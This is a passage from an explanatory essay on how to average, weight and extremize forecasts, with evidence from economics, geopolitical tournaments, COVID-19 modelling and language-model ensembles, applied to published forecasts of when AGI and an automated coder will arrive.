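With independent errors, r is zero and the formula reduces to s²/n, so averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the squared error to a hundredth of s². With r = 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts only cuts it to 0.505s², slightly more than the 0.5s² from averaging two independent forecasts.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out in general how many independent forecasters a correlated group is equivalent to. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give that result as a formula: n forecasters with correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. That number can't exceed 1/r, however large the group. At r = 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding ninety more raises that number by less than 0.2.

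Correlations this high are common. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Any two people's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as closely correlated, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures need some caution, since two good forecasters will agree partly because both are right, and only the correlation between their errors limits how much averaging helps.

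The practical advice from this work is to consult a modest number of people who think differently. Clemen cites an analysis by Robin Hogarth that recommended 6 to 20 forecasters, with more when they differ more, and another study in which the first two or three forecasts brought most of the improvement. Hogarth also found that adding a forecaster who lowers the group's correlation can improve the average more than adding one with a better individual record. For AI surveys, the formula means that polling thousands of respondents can measure very precisely what researchers believe, but their average date may be hardly more accurate than that of a dozen well-chosen people.

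### Shared bias

So far the errors have averaged out to zero over many questions. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate more realistically, as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias, which is a person's consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. If some forecasters lean early and others late, their biases partly cancel as well. Whatever remains after averaging is the shared bias, b, and it adds a term to the expected squared error:

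b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The first term doesn't depend on the number of forecasters, n, so adding more forecasters doesn't reduce it. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) when s is ten years.

| Forecasters averaged | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.5 and a shared bias of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years | 14.1 years |
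| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Correlated errors differ from shared bias when forecasters answer many questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each error behaves like the sum of a private part and a common part that all the forecasters share on that question. Over hundreds of questions, the common part makes some forecasts too early and others too late. A bias always points the same way, so an organiser with a long record could measure it and subtract it. The distinction hardly matters for a single event such as the arrival of AGI, because the common part takes only one value and shifts every forecast by the same amount, as a bias would.

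Neither kind of shared error is visible in the forecasts alone. If every member of a panel moved their date ten years later, the spread and the gain from averaging would stay the same. Panel members who nearly agree may be close to the truth, or they may have read the same few reports. The only way to tell which is to compare past forecasts with what happened.

### Results from fields with many outcomes

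Economists, statisticians and epidemiologists can make that comparison because hundreds or thousands of their questions have resolved. In 1989, Clemen compiled a bibliography of more than 200 items and called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy, whether they come from judgment, economic models or extrapolated trends. In one of the largest tests, a competition on 1,001 economic time series, two combinations did well against the individual methods, and the plain average was the better of the two.

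Clemen reports that averaging often produced dramatic improvements. Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (1989), which covers a literature of similar size, describes the gains as "consistent but modest" and criticizes the research for not establishing when combining works best. Averaging sometimes failed. In one study in Clemen's bibliography, economists' consensus forecasts did no better than simple models and left available information unused.

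A much larger test followed in 2018, when entrants in the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* forecast 100,000 real time series. According to the organisers' summary, *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The winning entry, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, had an error close to 10% lower than the simple combination used as the benchmark, a difference that most users would hardly notice.

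One of the simplest entries, described in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020), took the median of the forecasts from four standard statistical models and finished sixth. Overall, each model on its own had a percentage error 2.6% to 8.5% larger than the combination's. When the results were split by type of series, from yearly to hourly, and by two measures of error, a single model beat the combination in only two of 48 comparisons.

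The ranking of the four models changed from one type of series to another, so no single model would have done well on all of them. On hourly data, one model's error was more than twice the combination's. Much of the value of combining therefore came from avoiding an occasional very large error. The mean's error was also 16% larger than the median's on hourly data, though the two had nearly the same error over the whole competition.

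The Good Judgment Project tested forecasts that are more like forecasts about AI, because people made them about single events. It competed in tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, and that the organisers graded them with the Brier score.

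In these tournaments, other methods beat the plain average. *The Good Judgment Project*, by Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, compared four ways of using a panel of more than 2,000 forecasters. Both teams and prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) systematically outperformed averages of individual forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Atanasov and colleagues, reports an experiment covering 261 events over two seasons. It randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or to polls, in which they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. Team polls became more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the resulting probabilities.

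These comparisons show that a simple mean leaves information unused, at least when forecasters can talk to each other and the organisers know who has done well before. They aren't evidence against combining forecasts, because they compare one collective method with another.

### The COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 pandemic tested averaging under changing conditions, and a single data set shows both its strengths and its weaknesses. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of research groups and merged them weekly into one ensemble forecast. The hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

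Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, graded 28 of these models, including the ensemble, on weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, across 79 weeks and 55 places. Forecasts scored better when their ranges were narrow and still contained the outcome. Each model was compared with a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at last week's number. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, the best result of any model. Nine models did no better than the baseline.

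The ensemble performed best overall because it was consistent. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and the only one to rank in the top half on more than three quarters of its forecasts. Yet it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. This is expected mathematically, since an average is rarely the closest forecast and rarely among the worst. Its lead over the best individual models was small, and the runner-up had 37% less error than the baseline.

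The ensemble did poorly when the trend in deaths changed direction. The individual models generally forecast too few deaths while the numbers were rising and too many while they were falling, and the ensemble made the same error. During some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual number less than 80% of the time. For forecasts four weeks ahead, its worst week was in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 individual models did better.

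This is a shared bias, though its direction changed with the trend. Only 7 of the 28 models included explicit assumptions that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period, and some simply extended current trends. Averaging does not remove an assumption of continuity that many models share. Errors were larger at longer range. For the two groups that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, the 20-week errors were three to four times the one-week errors, mostly because the groups gave too little probability to a new surge.

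Cramer and colleagues reasonably warn against judging the ensemble by those weeks alone. Turning points are rare, and a test restricted to them would reward a model that predicts a dramatic change every week. But someone forecasting AGI doesn't have 79 weeks and 55 places over which to average out a bad forecast. If the arrival of AGI depends on a break in the trend, such as AI speeding up its own development, the weeks in which the ensemble failed may be the better comparison.

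### The needs of a decision, and the best forecaster

The main objection to the case for averaging is that the identity only compares the combined forecast with the average forecaster, and someone making a decision may care about something else.

Squared error penalizes a forecast that is ten years too early as much as one that is ten years too late, but a government that wants safety rules in force before AGI arrives has more to lose from the late forecast. If it plans for 2040 and AGI comes in 2030, the rules are useless, whereas if AGI comes in 2050, it has only acted early. Clemen strongly advocates combining forecasts but mentions the alternative of first checking whether the decision changes from one forecast to another. If the government would do the same thing under A's date and B's, there may be little point in combining them. If it would act differently, it can't tell from the average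 date which plan to follow. This objection is weaker against a linear pool, which keeps both possibilities, than against a single averaged date.

The other complaint is that the average may be less accurate than the best forecaster. If A predicts AGI in 2030 and B predicts 2050, their average of 2040 is closer than either forecast only if AGI arrives between 2035 and 2045. If it arrives in 2030, the average is off by ten years even though A was exactly right.

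Defenders of averaging reply that nobody can reliably name the best forecaster in advance. In the example, suppose someone is sure that either A or B is exactly right. Choosing the right one gives a squared error of zero, choosing the wrong one gives 400, and the blend gives 100 either way. Choosing therefore has a lower expected squared error only for someone who can pick correctly more than 75% of the time. If errors are measured in years without squaring, the threshold drops to 50%, and choosing is better for anyone who can pick more accurately than chance. The defenders' argument is therefore strong for people who consider large errors disproportionately bad, but much weaker for everyone else.

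The COVID-19 results support it for the single best model. Rankings changed by week and place, and every model was the most accurate somewhere. But skill persisted to some degree, since one individual model was among the top three in three of the pandemic's four phases.

Picking out a group of better forecasters is easier than picking the best one. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of how well people estimate correlations, found that averages improved most when they included only the experts who did particularly well individually. The Good Judgment researchers had hundreds of resolved questions to learn from, and could do something similar in advance. They used people's track records and behaviour to give more weight to the more skilled forecasters, as Pavel Atanasov explained in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*.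 Nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of AGI, so anyone choosing between AI forecasters has to judge them on shorter-term and easier questions.

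## The case for weighting and sharpening the average

A plain average gives a forecaster with years of good forecasts the same weight as one who has usually been wrong. It also doesn't account for what each of them knows. If three people think an event fairly likely for three unrelated reasons, their average is "fairly likely", although the three reasons together would justify more confidence. Critics of plain averaging want to weight forecasters by their past errors and sharpen the result by moving it away from 50%. The size of both corrections has to be estimated from past outcomes, which are scarce for the largest questions about AI.

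### Weights that minimise the error

In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts. Suppose C and D have each forecast many AI benchmark scores, and neither leans high or low overall. Their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. If C gets a weight of w and D gets the rest, the combination has an expected squared error, which Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, write as:

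w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose C's typical error is 4 percentage points, D's is 8, and their errors are uncorrelated. The weight on C that minimizes the combination's error is then 64/80, or 80%, which gives a typical error of 3.6 points. The plain average has a typical error of 4.5 points, so it does worse than C alone.

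| Typical errors of C and D | Correlation | Best weight on C | Error with best weights | Error of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 0 | 80% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.5 | 100% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.8 | 133% | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 8 and 10 | 0.5 | 71% | 7.6 | 7.8 |

In the second row, D adds nothing. In the third, D's weight is minus 33%, so if C forecasts a score of 50 and D forecasts 60, the best combination is about 47, below both of them. This happens because, at such a high correlation, D's errors are largely exaggerated versions of C's, so when D is well above C, both are probably too high. Claeskens and colleagues show that both weights stay between zero and one only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

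The last row is probably closer to most real panels, where forecasters have similar records and overlapping information. On such a panel, even someone who knew the best weights exactly would hardly improve on equal ones.

### Why equal weights often win

An organiser has to estimate the weights from past errors, and in practice the estimated weights often perform worse than equal ones. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. In their comparison, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best schemes were often those that adapted to the data little or not at all.

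The usual explanation is that the estimated weights are noisy. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the weight w is uncertain and unrelated to the forecasts' errors, the squared error grows by the variance of w times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights avoid this added error because nobody has to estimate them.

In the last row of the table, equal weights give a squared error about 7% above the minimum. Suppose the organiser instead estimates the best weights by regression from n past outcomes, with normally distributed errors that are independent from one question to the next. Noise in the estimates then raises the expected squared error above the minimum by a fraction 1/(n − 2), so estimated weights beat equal ones only from about 17 outcomes onwards. With ten forecasters there are nine weights to estimate, and the fraction becomes 9/(n − 10). If equal weights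 are again about 7% above the minimum, estimated weights need about 144 outcomes to beat them.

Weighting can work less well on real data than this calculation suggests. An organiser often estimates the weights from the same data that produced the forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that an estimated weight can easily be further from the true optimum than an equal weight, and that sudden changes in the process being forecast worsen the problem. For example, a forecaster who did best while AI progress came from larger training runs may lose that advantage once progress comes from another source.

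Weighting may still be useful despite the puzzle. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, whose 2009 paper is the standard account of the noise explanation, suggested that anyone who must estimate weights ignore the correlations between forecasters' errors and make each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's past squared error. This leaves much less to estimate. They also pointed out that in one well-known example the advantage of equal weights was too small to matter in practice.

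*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) found that, when combining three forecasting methods, inverse-error weights had a lower mean error than equal weights and cut the worst case from 9.7% to 2.8%. The weights were nearly equal almost everywhere and differed only where one method was clearly better, as on data for Hungary and Germany. Basing the weights on a shorter stretch of recent errors added noise and didn't help identify the better method.

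Another option is to learn the weights from artificial data. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated time series, each a blend of two standard models in known proportions, and the network learned to recover those proportions. This avoids the shortage of real outcomes, but it only works for processes we can simulate realistically, and there is no agreed simulator for the arrival of AGI.

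### Why an average can be too cautious

The second correction changes the average itself. Three forecasters might all start at even odds on whether AGI will arrive by 2035. One studies chip production, another benchmark scores and the third company finances. Each finds evidence that favours AGI by three to two, so each forecasts 60%, and their average is also 60%. Someone who had seen all three pieces of evidence, and knew them to be independent, would multiply the odds and get 27 to 8, or 77%. With ten such forecasters, the same calculation would give 98%.

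Extremizing tries to recover this lost confidence with a formula that raises the odds to a power a:

t = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With p = 0.6 and a = 3, the result is 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064), or 77%. The formula multiplies the log odds of the average by a. In this example, the right exponent is the number of forecasters if their evidence is completely separate, and 1 if they have all seen the same evidence. Most real groups fall somewhere in between, and their probabilities alone are not enough to determine where.

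Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, came to this explanation after a simpler one failed. They had first thought the limits of the probability scale were responsible. If the best available probability is 90%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't shift, because errors in each direction are still equally common. But the researchers found that extremizing improved medians too.

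Their second reason was that sensible forecasters allow for evidence they haven't seen. Someone with one or two strong clues knows that other clues might point the other way, and so reports 70% rather than 90%. That person may be perfectly calibrated, but the group's members together have many of the missing clues, so the group's median shouldn't be as cautious as each member had to be.

Baron and colleagues checked this on about 80 questions with two possible answers from the first year of the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical forecasts. They split each question's forecasters in half by self-rated expertise. The best exponent for the mean was 2.43 among the self-described experts, which would turn an average of 70% into 89%, and 3.08 among the rest, which would turn it into 93%. For the median, the best exponents were 1.78 and 2.34. These results fit the theory, since people who think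 they know less should keep their forecasts closer to 50%, and the median should need less correction than the mean.

Sharpening lowered the Brier score of the experts' mean forecast from 0.187 to 0.148 and that of the non-experts' from 0.196 to 0.139. Both improvements were large, and the non-experts' sharpened average was the more accurate of the two. These scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because the researchers chose the exponents on the same questions they used for grading, though leaving out one question at a time barely changed the exponents.

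*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) applied the same idea in a different order, averaging the forecasters' log odds first and multiplying afterwards. This method beat several widely used ones on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. It has an advantage over giving each forecaster a separate weight because only the multiplier has to be estimated, whatever the size of the panel.

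### Tests on resolved Metaculus questions

Jaime Sevilla, who went on to lead the research group Epoch AI, compared these methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes" had a loss of 0.652.

| Method | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
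|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized with a fitted exponent of about 1.5 | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremized away from the base rate | 0.377 | 0.340 |

Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default because of such results. But changing the weights mattered at least as much as changing the formula. A plain mean that favoured recent forecasts (0.392) beat a geometric mean of odds without that weighting (0.410), presumably because old forecasts lack new information. Recency weights also follow a fixed rule, so they avoid most of the estimation noise behind the combination puzzle.

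Sevilla had worried that extremizing looked good only because researchers picked the exponent after seeing the answers. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived an exponent without using past answers. They chose the one that does best under the least favourable arrangement of evidence, assuming each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before. For a large group it is about 1.73. With this exponent, and 50% as the starting point, the loss on the recency-weighted forecasts was 0.351, practically the same as with the fitted exponent. This is fairly good evidence, at least on Metaculus, that the gain doesn't come only from choosing the exponent in hindsight.

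The last row of the table is slightly optimistic because it starts from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly beforehand. But Sevilla found that this share had been fairly stable over time, so a forecaster could have guessed it reasonably well.

### When sharpening backfires

Extremizing assumes that the average is too cautious, and it can worsen a forecast's score far more than it can improve it. An exponent of 2.5 turns 80% into 97%. The log score then improves by about 0.2 if the event happens and gets worse by about 1.9 if it doesn't. So the change improves the expected score only if events the group puts at 80% happen more than 91% of the time.

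Sharpening an average can make it worse if it counts the same evidence repeatedly. Neyman gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it. A positive result raises the chance of disease to about 1%, and a second, independent positive result raises it to about 9%. But if the second test goes wrong whenever the first one does, it adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 1%. Forecasters of AI progress who all rely on METR's time horizons are much like two tests that go wrong together, as are forecasters on a public platform who can see one another's forecasts.

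Extremizing is meant to correct averages that are too moderate, but overconfident forecasters can make an average too extreme. Baron and colleagues later found data sets for which the best exponent was below 1, presumably because people's judgments were already much too extreme. When another forecaster tried an exponent of 2.5 on 847 Metaculus questions, the loss rose from 0.370 to 0.386. The same forecaster argued that Metaculus users had been underconfident before 2020 and that their calibration had since improved, so an exponent fitted to the early years would be too large for the later ones.

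It is also unclear which probability the average should move away from. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. If several forecasters with separate evidence average 30%, extremizing away from 50% with an exponent of 2 lowers the average to 16%, while extremizing away from the 10% base rate with the same exponent raises it to 62%.

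The later version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, always measures movement from the base rate. On several public data sets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, most often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. There is no base rate for whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and people who disagree about the answer often disagree about the starting point too.

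Sharpening the whole curve of a date forecast makes both early and late arrival look less likely. The Metaculus forecast in the first section gives AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. An exponent of 1.73 leaves the median at 2033, because even odds stay even at any power, but it cuts the chance by 2029 to 13%. The late tail shrinks in the same way. This happens only because someone chose 50% as the neutral point for every year. The evidence from yes-or-no questions about geopolitics doesn't support narrowing a forecast of AGI like this.

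### Language models with thousands of graded forecasts

Learned weights are much better suited to forecasts by AI systems, because a language model can answer thousands of questions that resolve within weeks or months. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used such forecasts to test whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one.

The researchers took their data from ForecastBench, a running test that collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and real-world data sets. The data covered 22,162 yes-or-no items from 30 rounds between July 2024 and June 2026. They kept one configuration from each model family and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, in which every member had answered at least 1,000 of the same items. That left 70 forecasters. In each group, they used a random half of the shared items for learning and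 the other half for testing. The model with the best Brier score on the test half was the benchmark, and they combined the others in pairs, 1,121 in all.

For each pair, the learned linear rule takes a weighted sum of the two probabilities, with weights chosen to minimise the Brier score on the learning half. The weights can't be negative but needn't add up to one, so the rule can also correct a pair whose forecasts are generally too high or too low.

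| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Plain average | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Learned log odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Learned weights clearly did better this time, as expected from the arithmetic of the combination puzzle. Even the smallest group had about 500 items to learn from, and with only two coefficients to estimate, noise in the estimates should raise the error by well under 1%. The advantage came from learning the weights, not from the number of forecasters. Learned linear combinations of two models matched or beat the benchmark in 11 of the 16 groups, combinations of three did so in 12, and combinations of four or five did so in 11.

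The log-odds rule had as much data as the linear rule and could have extremized, since its coefficients could also add up to more than one, but it did much worse. The methods that did best on human geopolitical forecasts are therefore not necessarily best for other forecasters.

Some features of the design make the result look stronger than it would be in practice. The 11 groups count as successes because at least one pair in each reached the benchmark, but nearly 72% of pairs fell short, so someone choosing a pair in advance might not have picked a successful one. The random split also put items from the same period, and sometimes parts of the same question, in both the training and test data. A harder test would learn the coefficients from earlier rounds and apply them to later ones. Peng and colleagues did check whether recalibrating single models could explain the gains, and found that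 in general it could not.

A fixed coefficient also gives a model the same weight on every question, even if the model is better at some than others. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) lets the weights vary by question. Each model gives a probability and a wager, which serves as its weight. Its payout is the wager multiplied by its lead over a baseline that depends only on the other models, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the wager. The best wager is then proportional to the model's expected lead, or zero if that lead is negative. On several question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, this did as well as methods that learn the weights centrally with access to each model's internal data. But the models learned how much to wager from the payouts on earlier questions, so this method also needs questions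 with known outcomes.

### Weighting AI timelines by opinion

AGI has not yet arrived, so an organiser has no past outcomes from which to learn the weights. The alternative is to ask people how much they trust each forecast. Epoch AI did this in a review of timelines for AGI and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. In the 2023 version, eight staff members weighted five quantitative models and, separately, five forecasts based on judgment.

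| Model | Basis | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Range of staff weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power needed, by comparison with brains and evolution | 47% | 50% | 14–83% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years of research without success so far | 11% | 28% | 8–50% |
| Phase transitions | Past shifts to faster economic growth | 8% | 16% | 4–29% |
| Insights | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | 8% | 3% | 0–15% |
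| Whole brain emulation | When people could simulate a human brain | 25% | 3% | 0–7% |

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool, treating each weight as the probability that the model's assumptions were right. This gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. Epoch AI combined the judgment-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that the forecasters had already considered everything they knew. This gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045.

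The weights made a large difference. The weights of the staff member who most trusted the biological anchors model, applied to the percentages in the table, give about a 41% chance by 2050. The weights of the one who trusted that model least give about 16%. No outcome could show which of them judged the models better. Epoch AI warned that the models' combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of combination.

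The judgment-based forecasts also overlapped. Ajeya Cotra, who had built the biological anchors model, derived her personal forecast from an updated version of it, and Holden Karnofsky based his partly on several of the models in the first group. Staff who gave Cotra's model a high weight tended to give her personal forecast a high weight too. The case for giving confident forecasters extra influence is weaker when they have read each other's work.

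When the forecasters in a group already have similar views, the choice of method matters less. Samotsvety, a team with strong records in forecasting contests, received the highest weight among the judgment-based forecasts, 40%. While updating the review, David Atkinson fitted a smooth curve to each team member's forecast and combined the curves by the geometric mean of odds. This gave a 28% chance by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median of 2043. Atkinson described the results as close to the team's own aggregate. Adamczewski found that the same formula breaks down on large surveys.

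### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project also sets its weights by judgment, but it applies them to methods and doesn't merge its authors' forecasts. In its August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues estimate when the "Automated Coder" from the first section will arrive. This is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its engineers than stop using it. The first of their three methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, the second extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the third uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

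A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

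The inputs are uncertain. Anthropic employees who answered a survey in April put their uplift at 4 on average, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study. METR warned that its figures were probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The same calculation gives September 2027 if the present uplift is 4 and May 2029 if it is 1.2.

Each author then weights the three methods, and the model combines the results in a weighted mixture, or linear pool. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because the level of uplift an Automated Coder would need is clearer and the trend seems closer to a steady exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability than either.

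The project published three forecasts side by side in August. All three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

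The three authors in this table nearly agree on how soon an Automated Coder might arrive, but they disagree widely on how late it might be. Their medians are about two years apart, while the dates by which they are 90% confident it will have arrived are 40 years apart. A single combined curve would hide this difference. Their forecasts give much the same answer to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2027, but very different answers to someone planning for the 2040s.

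Lifland and colleagues were surprised that the three methods gave similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. The agreement is some evidence of robustness, because time horizons, revenue and uplift can be misleading in different ways, so a flaw in one measure is less likely to have produced the date. The methods could also have disagreed, and the forecasters seem to have expected them to.

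But the three methods are far from independent. Each estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder will need, and the same model then estimates when companies will have that much. If that model is wrong about the growth of effective compute, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. By the formula for correlated forecasters in the previous section, three methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

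The same people also choose the inputs, and they know what dates they gave last time. Some inputs leave a lot of room for judgment. In the April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon because a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was impressive. This freedom can affect the forecast even if nobody adjusts inputs deliberately, because an author who gets a date that seems implausible is likely to look harder at the assumptions behind it than an author who gets the expected one.

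The authors' forecasts are also not independent of each other. The survey data suggested that uplift doubles about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. Using three and a half months would move the result of the simple calculation from May 2028 to November 2027. In April the authors also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies, who expected automated AI research sooner than the authors did. Deferring to well-informed colleagues may well improve each forecast, but it makes agreement between the forecasts less informative. Extremizing their average would count the shared opinions more than once.

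A stronger check would come from people who choose their own inputs and don't start from the project's model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) comes closer, although it forecasts a different milestone. METR also criticises the AI Futures Project's model, as it stood in February, for depending too heavily on time horizons. Changing one input, which determines whether time-horizon growth speeds up, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suggested that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range considerably, and by August uplift had become the project's preferred method. The time-horizon method now agrees with the uplift method at the project's chosen settings, but another defensible setting could put the two about twenty years apart.

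## The case for one broad distribution

When no track record shows which forecaster to trust, an organiser has to choose the weights by judgment. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines instead of siding with the short or the long camp. If well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, the date is very uncertain, and everyone's forecast should be wide enough to reflect that.

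### From disagreement to a wide curve

Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with people's, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His argument starts from the experts' wide disagreement. In early 2025, Amodei thought that AI resembling a country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps are responding to evidence, and since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later while Erdil's has moved earlier. Someone who puts nearly all their probability on a few years must assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Ord objects that, when two people are equally well informed, the other person sees things more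 clearly half the time.

Many of these experts are also individually very uncertain, even Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the short-timelines camp. In every forecast in Epoch AI's 2023 review, the probability took at least 50 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Ord suggests that a mixture (a linear pool) of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice.

Ord's own distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. It gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. Under this distribution, AI could transform the world within a few years, as campaigners say, but 10 to 20 years is more likely, as sceptics say. Ord suspects that much of the public argument is between people describing different parts of the same distribution.

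Modellers sometimes widen their forecasts by hand, so the width of a published forecast depends partly on how much its author distrusts the model. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, the model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had also moved an earlier model's median from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident than the model, because the model's three methods agreed.

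Finally, Ord argues that a single year is a poor summary of such a wide curve. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Everyone associated with a named year can also lose credibility if it passes without incident, which Ord expects to happen to some extent in 2027.

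Ord imagines a policymaker hearing all this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord calls that "a pretty good summary", though he admits it leaves out some of the information. It leaves out quite a lot, including the 63% chance that Kokotajlo's figures give to it happening before January 2033. A government told only that he has no idea might reasonably do nothing, but it would probably act if it heard the 63% figure.

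### Planning for early and late arrival

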